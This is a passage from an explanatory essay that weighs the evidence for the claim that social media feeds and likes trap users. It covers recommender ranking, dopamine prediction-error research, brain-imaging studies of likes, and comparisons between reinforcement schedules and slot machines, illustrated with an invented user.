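# Do feeds and likes trap people in trivial pursuits? The evidence on dopamine, compulsive use and escape from past choices

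## What is claimed, and the premises it rests on

Most social media services open on a feed, a stream of items that the user scrolls or swipes through. On the largest services, software picks and orders those items separately for each person. Critics often claim that these services trap people. They say that unpredictable rewards, such as a burst of likes or an unusually good video, act on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain involved in learning from reward, until people cannot stop. In their account, the software then keeps showing people more of whatever they clicked on before.

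The charge now has official backing. The European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". Social media companies have also been held liable for harm to children in two American cases.

Hanna, an invented user, posts photographs of old shopfronts, checks their likes several times a day, and watches short videos in bed until later than she meant to. People who believe feeds trap their users would say that Hanna is stuck. Whether they are right depends partly on how her feed works.

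### How a feed works

A like is a tap on a heart or thumb icon to signal approval, and the app usually adds it to a count the poster can see. A notification is a message the app sends to the phone's screen, whether or not the app is open, for instance when someone likes Hanna's photograph. Autoplay starts a video without the viewer asking for it. Endless scrolling loads more items before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed has no last page.

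Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users that combines autoplay with an endless feed. The app opens on a full-screen video that is already playing and repeats until the user swipes to the next one. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The average stay is roughly 1.8 hours.

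Software called a recommender system chooses which videos each user sees and in what order. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the logic plainly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, and several companies have since published details of their own systems. When Hanna opens the app at eleven at night, roughly the following happens.

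The software first narrows billions of videos to a set of candidates, because it cannot examine them all closely while the user waits. The platform removes what its rules forbid, and then a quick, rough filter picks out items with some promise, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains. Narayanan puts the usual number of candidates at a few hundred, but on the Chinese platform it is several million. X, formerly Twitter, draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from other accounts' posts that match the user's history (X, 2026).

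A statistical model then estimates how likely Hanna is to respond to each candidate post in various ways, such as liking it, sharing it or blocking whoever made it. The model works from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Much of that record comes from other people, so Hanna's feed reflects what people like her did as well as what she did herself. Narayanan sums up the calculation as a question about how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post, and *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, likens the method to an actuary's.

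Ranking turns these estimates into one number. X multiplies the probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The company sets the weights, and adjusting them can change the order of posts even when the user's tastes stay the same. In a made-up example, a like and a complete viewing each have a weight of 1. Hanna has a 2% chance of liking a clip of a street fight and a 50% chance of watching it to the end, so the clip scores 0.52. A lesson in darkroom printing, with chances of 10% and 30%, scores 0.40 and ranks lower. If the company raises the weight of a like to 4, the fight scores 0.58 and the lesson scores 0.70, so the lesson ranks higher.

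Platforms adjust the selection before users see it. X's software lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, picks the highest-scoring posts, and then removes deleted posts, spam and gore. Platforms also mix in unfamiliar material, partly to see whether the user responds. The Chinese app then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.

The app logs what Hanna does with each of them, and engineers use the log to train the next version of the model. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), every display of a post can serve as a training example, with the user's response as its label, though the engineers keep only a random tenth of the displays that drew no click. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Engineers at Disney+,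 a film and television service, retrain the homepage ranking model several times a week on months of viewing history, according to *DRanker* (2026). X's software also fetches the user's recent engagement each time it builds a feed, so tonight's taps can affect the feed before the model is retrained.

This creates a feedback loop, because the recommender learns from choices that its earlier recommendations helped produce. Luo and colleagues observed this loop in an experiment about people with Hanna's bedtime habits. For about a week in 2022, the platform slightly raised the scores of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only to randomly chosen users between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until one such video had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

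Their explanation is that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity material to some of these users, so it had almost no record of whether they would watch it. The reminders supplied that record, and more celebrity material followed. Random assignment gives good grounds for believing that the campaign caused the rise. The explanation is less certain, because it rests on how the contents of the feeds changed afterwards. If it is right, a feed can keep leaving out something a person would enjoy because it has never shown it to them, and a small prompt can be enough to change that.

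A like rewards Hanna, who posted the photograph, and also provides data that changes what the person who tapped sees next. The claim that feeds and likes trap people in trivial pursuits draws on both functions, but its history is mostly about the reward.

### Where the charge comes from

The psychology goes back to B. F. Skinner, who put rats and pigeons in chambers where pressing a lever or pecking a disc sometimes produced food. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) is his account of the approach for a wide readership. He recorded how the animals' rate of responding changed with the rule for giving food. One such rule is the variable-ratio schedule, which gives a reward after an unpredictable number of responses. In a passage from his collected papers, reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022), Skinner called it "the heart of all gambling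 devices and systems". His example was the pathological gambler, who does a great deal for very little net gain.

Skinner did not think that the schedule led only to ruin. In a later passage of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4*, he describes the same schedule acting on explorers, scientists and composers, whose persistence people attribute to "dedication rather than compulsion or irrationality". This makes it harder to infer compulsion directly from unpredictable reward, or triviality from compulsion.

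In *Addiction by Design*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll drew on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas to describe the "machine zone", a trance in which slot-machine players lose track of their worries and even of their bodies. She later saw the same design in phone apps as in slot machines. Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026) reduces that design to four features: solitude, bottomlessness, speed and teasing.

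Skinner and Schüll, who are often cited together, point to different mechanisms. Schüll found that the addicts among her players played to keep playing, no longer to win. If so, the unpredictable jackpot may matter less than the fast, unbroken rhythm. Hanna's checking for likes looks more like Skinner's account, and her hour of videos in bed looks more like Schüll's.

The claim that apps deliberately tease their users deserves some suspicion. Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist, told the same outlet that apps work out what a user wants and then hold it back, offering things that come gradually closer. In Narayanan's account, psychologists help to design the interface, but the ranking software only looks for patterns in behaviour. Its recommendations usually miss. On most platforms users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little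 over 5%. A system that misses this often will produce plenty of near misses without any plan to tease, though Hanna may still feel teased.

Eyal and Hoover's *Hooked*, first published in 2014, turned the psychology into a manual for businesses. It describes a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. In Hanna's case, a notification arrives (trigger), she opens the app (action), she finds three likes or sixty (variable reward), and she posts another photograph (investment), which sets up the next notification. The book illustrates variable reward with a fridge. People don't keep opening a fridge to see the light come on, but they might if a different treat appeared each time.

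Eyal also explicitly linked variable rewards to compulsion. In *Want to Hook Your Users*, a post on his website Nir and Far, he wrote that Skinner's mice seemed to press the lever compulsively when a press might bring a large treat, a small one or nothing. Skinner worked mainly with rats and pigeons, and a variable-ratio schedule varies the number of presses needed for a reward, whereas Eyal's example also varies the reward's size. But Eyal holds that habit-forming products can do far more good than harm. As he describes it, the hook works just as well for prayer as for gossip, and his case studies are a Bible app and a fitness app.

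Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, brought the word "dopamine" forcefully into the public argument in November 2017. In Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he said that the people who built applications like Facebook had asked how to take up as much of users' time and attention as possible. Their answer, he said, was to give users "a little dopamine hit every once in a while" through a like or a comment, which would get them to post more and so collect more likes. He called this a "social-validation feedback loop" and said that its inventors had consciously understood it.

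This is good evidence of what one founder believed the design was for, but not of anyone's dopamine, which Parker had not measured. His loop also concerns people who post, so it leaves out the hour Hanna spends watching strangers' videos, when nobody is approving of her. The idea spread well before the research. In *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box*, one of the scientists who eventually tested it recalls finding hardly any studies of whether basic reward learning could explain what people do on social media.

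### The five premises

Put together, the charge runs as follows.

1. Reward: platforms deliver unpredictable rewards, and these drive learning through dopamine.
2. Compulsion: this makes use compulsive, so that it continues against the person's own intention or despite harm the person recognises.
3. Recycling: recommender systems feed people's past choices back to them.
4. No exit: users cannot readily get out, whether by changing the feed or by leaving it.
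5. Triviality: what they are held to is trivial.

Therefore social media traps people in trivial pursuits that their own past clicks picked out.

The reward premise gets most of the attention, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose Hanna watches videos at one in the morning because she is lonely, or because the phone is on the pillow. If she cannot stop, she is as stuck as she would be if dopamine were the cause. The reward premise is a proposed explanation of the trap, and it matters for choosing a remedy. Hiding the count of likes makes sense only if the likes are what keep people on the feed.

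Compulsion and recycling are separate conditions, though both sound like being stuck. Hanna might be unable to put the phone down while the feed shows her something new every night. She would then be using the app compulsively, but her past choices wouldn't be limiting what she sees. Or she might watch contentedly for ten minutes, stop without effort, and find the same shopfronts every time she returns, long after she has lost interest in them. The full conclusion requires both conditions, and also that she has no way out and that what she watches is trivial.

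| If only this premise fails | What can still be true |
|---|---|
| Reward | People are stuck in trivial pursuits, for some reason other than unpredictable reward |
| Compulsion | People use the app as they intend to, but their feed is narrow, trivial and hard to change |
| Recycling | People cannot stop watching trivial things, though the things vary and need not match their old choices |
| No exit | Feeds pull people back towards trivial things, and those who want to get out can do so |
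| Triviality | People are held against their will to something that may be worth doing |

Several of these weaker conclusions would be serious on their own. If an app keeps someone awake against her will, she has a complaint even if the videos are excellent. But the full charge is harder to establish because all four of its premises must be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

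It also matters how many people the charge is about. Scientific American's *Is social media addictive* quotes Bradley Zicherman, who treats young patients at Stanford and thinks it right to speak of social media addiction, and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky, who regards addictive use as the severe end of a broader category of problematic use. Both could be right about the patients in Zicherman's clinic, but we could conclude very little from their cases about Hanna, who loses an hour's sleep twice a week and is annoyed with herself in the morning.

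## What dopamine does when a reward arrives

In the account that has led the field since the 1990s, dopamine helps an animal learn what to expect. A reward that arrives exactly as expected produces no burst of dopamine activity, however pleasant it is. Most neuroscientists think it is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, to call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical. Sean Parker's "little dopamine hit" reflects that popular idea, in which a like releases dopamine, the dopamine feels good, and Hanna comes back for more.

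### Learning from surprise

The first evidence came from recordings of single brain cells in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a monkey touched a lever when a light came on and then got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons (the cells that release dopamine) fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

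The juice presumably tasted as good after training as before, so the burst can't simply have been the pleasure of drinking it. Schultz and colleagues argued that it matched a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The simplest version of the idea takes two lines:

δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

Here r is the reward received, V is the reward expected, and δ is the error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much each error changes the next expectation.

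Suppose that each like counts as one unit of reward, that Hanna starts out expecting none, and that α is 0.2. Her first photograph gets 10 likes, so the error is 10 and her expectation rises to 2. The second also gets 10, so the error is 8 and her expectation rises to 3.6. If every post gets 10 likes, the first four errors are 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.12, and the tenth is about 1.3. If she fully expected the 10 likes, the error would be zero and her expectation would not change.

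This version leaves out timing, and so cannot explain why the monkeys' neurons came to fire at the light. Schultz and colleagues used a fuller rule that runs from moment to moment:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) now stands for all the reward still to come, and γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a simple example, γ is 1 and Hanna has learned that a notification means ten likes. When her phone buzzes unexpectedly, she has received nothing yet, but her expectation jumps from 0 to 10, so the error is +10. When she opens the app and finds the ten likes, the error is 10 + 0 − 10, which is zero. If the notification turns out to be an advertisement, the error is −10. On this account, a buzz can trigger more dopamine activity than the likes that follow it.

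Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. Better evidence comes from an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially switched on rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the new cue. So the part of the reward premise that links dopamine to learning has good support, at least in animals.

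### Why unpredictable likes need not lead to growing use

Hanna's likes vary from post to post. Suppose that each post gets either 0 or 20 likes, at random and equally often. The average is still 10, so her expectation rises to about 10 and stays near it. From then on, nearly every post produces an error of roughly +10 or −10, however long she has been posting. To this extent, the claim that unpredictable rewards keep dopamine neurons responding is correct.

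But the errors average out to zero. If Hanna expects 10 likes, a post with 20 raises her expectation to 12 and a post with none lowers it to 8. Over many posts, her expectation stays around 10, so she values posting about as much as she would if every photograph earned exactly 10 likes. She may keep posting often because 10 likes are worth having, but under this rule, lasting surprise alone doesn't explain why she would post more this year than last.

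Good surprises may also teach more than bad ones. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) puts the range at about 270% above the resting rate for good surprises and only 55% below it for bad ones. The paper's simulations shrink negative errors to a sixth of their size to mimic the firing, but do not shrink them for learning, because the animal would then learn the wrong values. If Hanna did learn only a sixth as much from disappointments, her expectation would still level off, but at around 17 likes instead of 10. She would overrate posting, perhaps by enough to matter.

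Another possibility is that people chase the surprise itself. Walker, in *Memory and the Brain*, quotes Schultz calling dopamine neurons "little devils in our brain that drive us towards more rewards", with the wish for a bigger car or house as an example. By this account, once Hanna expects ten likes, only fifteen will satisfy her. This may well be true of people, but it doesn't follow from the learning rule. A learner that uses the rule to make choices picks whatever it expects to bring the most reward, and uses errors only to correct that expectation.

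Uncertainty may instead be attractive in its own right. The usual evidence is an experiment in which monkeys saw one of five pictures, each signalling a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice two seconds later. The dopamine neurons' quick bursts behaved much as prediction errors should. But the neurons' average firing also rose slowly during the wait, most when the chance of juice was 50% and not at all when the outcome was certain. The experimenters suggested that this signal might be related to risk-taking.

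Veissière and Stendel (2018), in *Hypernatural Monitoring*, apply the result to phones. They write that a cue followed by a reward half the time provokes the most anxiety, and that notifications follow this unpredictable pattern, which draws people into a cycle of addiction. The monkey experiment is weak support for these claims. The experimenters did not measure anxiety, and the monkeys could not choose whether to take part. The monkeys licked most in anticipation when the juice was certain, and fewer than a third of the neurons showed a significant rise in activity even when the chance of juice was 50%. Veissière and Stendel also offer no measurement showing that notifications bring a reward half the time.

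Niv and colleagues doubted that the climb signaled uncertainty. In their model, the error at the end of one trial moves a little earlier on each later trial, until it reaches the moment the picture appears. Good and bad errors should then cancel out during the wait, but because the neurons can speed up much more than they can slow down, averaging many trials produces a false upward slope. Their other objection matters more for feeds. The climb begins only after the animal has seen the picture, too late to influence an earlier decision to gamble. If two options pay the same on average and only one is risky, the bursts at the moment of choice don't favor the risky one.

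*Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty* (Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz, 2005), the experimenters' reply, is fairly convincing on the averaging. The experimenters found that firing seemed to climb within single trials. If the climb came from old errors, firing should also have been higher when the last showing of the same picture had ended in juice, but 51 of 54 neurons showed no significant difference. The reply answers the point about choice less well. Fiorillo and colleagues are right that people don't treat a 10% chance of $100 as equal to a certain $10, and that the standard models miss this, but many people would take the certain $10.

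A wider range of possible rewards may not produce bigger dopamine bursts, either. *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz) found that the neurons adjust their sensitivity to match the range. When a picture signalled two possible amounts of juice, the larger amount produced about the same burst whether the two were close together or far apart. If likes work similarly, a post that might earn 0 or 200 likes may not produce a much bigger burst in Hanna's dopamine neurons than one that might earn 0 or 20.

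### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offer another explanation of how dopamine could lead to excessive use. They distinguish wanting, the motivation to obtain something, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and link dopamine mainly to wanting.

Berridge and Robinson's best evidence comes from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips normally at sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels go after sweet food more eagerly but show no more signs of enjoying it. In Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems over-responsive to anything associated with the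 drug, so their craving grows while their pleasure stays the same or shrinks.

This account fits a common complaint about phones better than the idea that dopamine is a pleasure chemical. Hanna may feel a strong urge to check her likes yet get almost no pleasure from it. In this account, wanting also grows stronger with repetition, which the simple learning rule doesn't explain. But the evidence for that growth comes from research on drugs, and people can open an app they don't enjoy for more ordinary reasons, such as boredom or waiting for a message. Researchers have since looked for the split between wanting and liking in TikTok users.

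Berridge and Robinson's theory is compatible with prediction errors, since dopamine might serve both learning and motivation. Dudhabhate and Costa list other findings that are harder to reconcile with the standard account. Many dopamine neurons do not behave like error signals, especially outside one pathway to the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that is active in many tasks involving reward. Dopamine there also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a modified version of the theory can account for that. The theory has more trouble explaining why dopamine helps animals learn links between events when no reward is involved. One proposal is that dopamine signals many kinds of prediction error, not just errors about how good something is. Costa and others supported this proposal with new experiments in 2025. Dudhabhate and Costa still regard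 the original finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to improve the theory substantially or abandon it.

If the broader proposal is right, it might apply better to Hanna's hour of videos than to her likes. She cannot predict what the next clip will contain, so each one could produce a prediction error even if none is especially good. But a walk through an unfamiliar town could do the same. The more kinds of surprise dopamine responds to, the weaker a dopamine response is as evidence that an activity is rewarding, let alone addictive.

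### What scientists have measured in people

*The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (Sherman, Payton, Hernandez and two colleagues, 2016) is the best-known brain study of likes. The researchers asked 34 teenagers aged 13 to 18 to submit photographs from their own Instagram accounts, and told them that about 50 other teenagers had already seen the pictures. Each teenager then viewed 148 photographs in a scanner, including 40 of their own, for three seconds each. The researchers had made up the likes, giving half of the photographs a high number (23 to 45) and half a low one (0 to 22).

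In the 32 teenagers with usable scans, the nucleus accumbens was more active when they saw their own photographs with many likes than with few. The left nucleus accumbens also responded more to other people's ordinary photographs when they had many likes. The number of likes made no difference there for pictures of risky behaviour, such as smoking cannabis.

Sherman and colleagues divided each teenager's photographs at random, within groups of similar content, so the likes themselves probably caused the difference. But the study used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, not dopamine. Many other brain regions also responded to the teenagers' own popular photographs, including areas involved in thinking about other people. The researchers did not ask how many likes each teenager expected, so they cannot separate a response to reward from a response to surprise. They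 also did not test whether teenagers with stronger responses went on to use Instagram more.

The finding has held up in a slightly older group. *Peer Influence Via Instagram* (Sherman, Greenfield and colleagues, 2018) reported on 61 people aged 13 to 21, though many of them were the original teenagers. The new evidence came from 26 university students, whose nucleus accumbens also responded more to their own photographs when these had many likes (*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*). Mirella Dapretto, a senior author of the teenage study, expects a larger effect in real life, when the likes come from people who matter to the viewer (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Media ‘Likes’ Impact Teens’ Brains and Behavior*). She may be right, but people also get used to the likes they usually receive.

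*Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity reflects smartphone social activity* (Westbrook, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a small dose of a radioactive substance through the body, to estimate how readily the brains of 22 healthy adults could make dopamine. The study also logged every touch of their phone screens, typically for about a month. Participants who made a larger share of their touches in social apps, including messaging apps, had a lower capacity to make dopamine in part of the putamen, a region involved in movement and learned behaviour.

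This result doesn't show that apps flood the brain with dopamine. The capacity to make dopamine was reliably linked only to the share of touches that were in social apps, not to the number of touches in those apps or in total. The phone logging began on average 328 days after the scan, and a correlation cannot show whether the apps affected dopamine, dopamine affected the choice of apps, or something else affected both. Westbrook and colleagues also point out that a study of gambling addiction had found a higher capacity, not a lower one.

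The measure has another problem. *Dopamine Synthesis Capacity is Associated with D2/3 Receptor Binding* (Berry, Shah and colleagues, 2017) compared several PET measures in 40 healthy adults and found no association between how much dopamine people could make and how much they released when given a stimulant. Earlier small studies had also reported correlations of 0.6 or more between this capacity and working memory and impulsive behaviour, but *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, a much larger study, found no such links. Westbrook and colleagues call for replication with more people.

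The study of likes measured blood flow, and the study of apps measured the capacity to make dopamine months before it logged people's app use. Neither measured dopamine release while someone was using a feed. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026), a review of research on status and the brain, rates the imaging evidence on teenagers' responses to their peers as moderate. It calls the evidence that online status keeps people in a self-reinforcing loop "limited or extrapolated", which seems fair.

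### From "it engages dopamine" to "it is addictive"

Even clear evidence that likes release dopamine would fall far short of proving them addictive, because many things not usually considered addictive engage dopamine too. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to a morsel of apple. Using PET, Valorie Salimpoor and colleagues found in 2011 that people released dopamine while listening to music that gave them chills. Veissière and Stendel write that social interaction activates the brain's dopamine circuits whether it takes place on a phone or face to face.

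*Addiction as a disorder of belief* explains that the dopamine response ought to fade as a reward becomes expected. Cocaine and amphetamine, however, chemically prolong dopamine's effects whatever the user expected, which a like does not do. Some researchers therefore model addiction as a prediction error without limit, though Dudhabhate and Costa stress that this is disputed. If a drug guarantees an error of at least 5 on every dose and α is 0.2, its expected value rises by at least 1 each time and never levels off.

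Gambling is the best reply to all this, since some people ruin themselves on slot machines, which contain no drug either. Dopamine may also be involved. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports PET scans of people with gambling disorder, taken in connection with a card game. Dopamine release was highest among those who chose the better decks at a moderate rate and lower among those who chose them very rarely or very often, which resembles the pattern for uncertainty in monkeys. Critics of feeds can add that meals fill people up and conversations end, whereas a feed supplies surprises every few seconds, for almost no effort, for as long as the user likes.

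This reply works against anyone who thinks that likes must be harmless because apples are, but it doesn't make the original inference valid. A feed differs from a conversation in its speed, its endless supply and the small effort it takes, all of which can be observed without brain scans. Whether these features make people unable to stop is a question about behaviour. Veissière and Stendel, who believe in smartphone addiction, admit that its neurochemistry is unknown.

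Researchers could test for a dopamine loop more directly by asking people how many likes they expect and then controlling how many they receive. The average would be the same for everyone, but the likes would be more predictable for some people than for others. If the loop is real, people should return sooner or post more after getting more likes than they expected, and unpredictable likes should increase use over time. Records of when people post can help test part of this without measuring the brain.

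It is harder to show that dopamine is responsible. PET can detect dopamine release over many minutes of scrolling, but it is too slow to isolate the effect of a single like, and the experiment would need a comparison such as chatting with a friend. Kenneth Kishida and colleagues recorded much faster changes in dopamine in 2016, but they did so in patients undergoing brain surgery, so few people could be studied this way while scrolling. A more practical method is to give some people a drug that alters dopamine signalling and others a placebo, as Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues did in a 2006 study of learning from money. Such drugs can also make people sluggish, so researchers would have to check that any effect was specific to likes. If people still responded just as strongly to unexpected likes after a drug dampened their dopamine, the dopamine loop would be the wrong explanation for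 their checking, even if they still could not stop.

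## Whether likes and feeds pay out like slot machines

The slot-machine comparison concerns the rule that determines when an action is rewarded, which psychologists call a schedule of reinforcement. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the main schedules in a 1957 book based mostly on experiments with pigeons.

### Ratio and interval schedules

On a ratio schedule, an animal earns a reward by making a certain number of responses, such as lever presses. On an interval schedule, it earns the reward with its first response after a certain time has passed, and earlier responses earn nothing. The required number or time can be fixed or variable.

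| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical pattern of responding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses, such as every tenth | Fast runs, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of responses, averaging ten, say | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time, such as a minute | Slow at first, then faster as the minute runs out |
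| Variable interval | The first response after an unpredictable time, averaging a minute, say | Steady but slower |

Strictly speaking, a slot machine runs on a random-ratio schedule, where every response has the same chance of paying out, rather than the closely related variable-ratio schedule. Doyle, Freeman and Huskinson (2025), in *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, give the example of a 5% chance per response, or an average of one reward for every 20 responses. *Strain-specific changes in nucleus accumbens transcriptome and motivation for palatable food reward*, a study of mice working for milk, states that random-ratio schedules produce high and consistent rates of responding, above those on fixed-ratio or interval schedules.

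The reason is probably that pressing more often gets the rat more food on a ratio schedule. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* gives the expected reward per minute as the chance of reward per press multiplied by the number of presses per minute, so a rat that presses twice as often gets twice as much. On a variable-interval schedule, faster pressing adds less and less food. Suppose food becomes available an average of ten minutes after the rat collects the last piece. A rat that presses at random moments gets about 3 pieces an hour if it presses 6 times an hour, about 5.5 at 60 presses and about 5.9 at 600.

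### Why occasional rewards make behaviour slow to stop

An animal that has earned food with only some of its lever presses will usually keep pressing longer after the food stops than one that earned food every time. *Attention is all they need* (2024), a paper on the economics of attention, cites Skinner for this effect and presents it as one source of apps' power. Experimenters also use the effect. In *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues*, rats had to poke their noses into a hole to bring out a lever they associated with alcohol. The number of pokes required varied from one to three, because unpredictability can help keep animals from giving up during a session.

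One explanation is that the animal cannot easily tell that the rewards have ended. A single failure suggests that something has changed if every earlier press brought food. But if each press had a random one-in-ten chance of bringing food, ten presses in a row would fail about 35% of the time, and it would take 44 failures in a row for the probability to drop below 1%.

The simple prediction-error rule wrongly predicts that, once the food stops, a rat that was fed on a tenth of its presses will give up sooner than a rat that was fed on every press. The always-fed rat comes to expect 1 unit per press, and the other comes to expect 0.1. If each failure cuts the expectation by a fifth, the always-fed rat needs about ten failures to reach the expectation that the other rat started with. The rarely fed rat's persistence must come from something else, such as what it has learned about how long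 runs of unrewarded presses last.

*Attention is all they need* treats variable and intermittent reward as the same thing, but an intermittent reward can be predictable, as when food comes after exactly every tenth press. So continuing to press long after the food stops is not, by itself, evidence that unpredictability has a powerful effect.

The effect is also less relevant to feeds than it sounds, because it concerns what happens after rewards end, and on a feed they seldom do. It might explain why Hanna sits through forty dull videos on a bad night, but not why she opened the app. If she deletes the app for a month, she never swipes without reward in that time, so she may unlearn very little before she comes back.

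### Swiping, checking and posting

Swiping is ratio-like, in that more swipes bring more good videos. If one video in ten is good, 60 swipes yield about 6 good videos and 120 yield about 12. The one-in-ten figure is invented but plausible, since TikTok users engage with a little over 5% of what the app recommends. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives Underlying Excessive and Problematic Social Networking*, liken the newsfeed to a slot machine because the next post might always be the interesting one. The match is imperfect. A slot machine's odds do not depend on who has been playing or how, but the feed's software puts its best guesses near the top and learns from each response, so Hanna's odds change as she swipes.

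Likes pile up until Hanna checks for them, whereas on the rat's schedule the next piece of food isn't on its way until the rat has collected the last one. If 6 likes arrive in an hour, a single check at the end of the hour collects all 6. Sixty checks collect the same 6, provided the last one comes at the end of the hour, and at least 54 of those checks find nothing new. Checking more often only lets Hanna see each like a little sooner.

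Interval schedules also carry a risk. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reports that habits form more easily on variable-interval schedules than on variable-ratio ones. In psychology, a habit is behaviour that a cue sets off and that continues even when its result has lost value. A rat on a ratio schedule keeps learning that pressing more brings more food. On an interval schedule, how often the rat presses makes hardly any difference, so it has less chance to notice the link between pressing and food. If people are similar, Hanna's checking could become a habit more easily than her swiping, even though swiping is the one that resembles gambling.

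Some evidence suggests that the two behaviours differ in people too. Wadsley and colleagues surveyed 411 young adults and found that frequent checking was associated with a desire for social rewards and enjoyable content. Spending long hours on the sites was associated with other motives: self-expression, recording life events and negative interactions with other people. A survey done at one moment cannot show that the motives caused the use, but the results count against treating "social media use" as one behaviour rewarded on one schedule.

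Posting is slow and takes effort. Hanna has to find a shopfront, photograph it and choose a picture, and then other people decide whether to like it. More posts will probably earn her more likes in total, so posting resembles a ratio schedule until her friends tire of shopfronts.

| | Slot machine | Swiping | Checking for likes | Posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A result every few seconds | A new video every few seconds, if the user wants | A check takes seconds, but likes come in their own time | Minutes or hours of work, then a wait |
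| Stake | Money on every spin | Time and attention | Time and attention | Effort, and standing with other people |
| Loss | Money, which the player may try to win back | A dull video | Nothing new | A photograph that people ignore |
| Near miss | Two matching symbols, with the third just out of line | A clip that starts well and disappoints | A notification about something else | Fewer likes than the user hoped for |
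| Who sets the odds | The maker and the casino, within the law | Ranking software, video makers and the user's own record | Other people, and the app's rules for notifications | Other people, and the software that decides how many of them see the post |

The comparison with slot machines is weakest on losses. Gamblers often ruin themselves by chasing money they have already lost. Swiping has no close equivalent, because watching more videos can't recover the time already spent. Posting comes closer. Wadsley and colleagues describe "chasing the like", in which people post to get ever more likes and delete whatever gets too few.

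Casinos and platforms also have different incentives. A casino has to keep large wins rare because it pays for every jackpot, but a platform loses nothing when Hanna enjoys a video. If its software could find her ten good videos out of ten, the company would have no obvious reason to hide nine of them, unless it learned that a mixture kept her watching for longer.

Swiping is a good match for slot machines in speed. Users of the Chinese video platform described earlier get a new video about every 16 seconds. Speed may matter more than the usual argument about uncertain rewards allows. Zack, St George and Clark (2020) regard uncertainty about reward as the defining feature of gambling, and look to it to explain why gambling can become addictive when pleasures such as a warm bath presumably cannot. But few rewards are less certain than a lottery prize, and the philosopher Lorenzo Manuali (2025)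 notes in *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* that researchers usually place lotteries at the mild end of gambling and video slots at the intense end.

Manuali therefore counts a short wait for the reward as a separate feature, alongside uncertainty, running scores, and physically striking features. Manuali thinks each of the four probably makes an activity more addictive, though none is necessary and even all four together don't guarantee addiction. Manuali also points out that gamblers value a reliable trance, which Schüll called the machine zone. On that view, Hanna might swipe for an hour because she knows how it will make her feel, even though she can't predict the videos.

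### Whether platforms set the schedule

Some critics think that companies make rewards unpredictable on purpose. *The Struggle for Human Attention* treats uncertainty as inherent to social media's interfaces and describes users as anxiously hoping for the jackpot. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) lists likes, tokens and enjoyable content among the rewards that platforms offer on "intermittent or obscured reinforcement schedules". Users can see that the rewards are irregular, but it is harder to tell from outside whether anyone tuned them that way, because friends looking at their phones at different times would also make rewards irregular.

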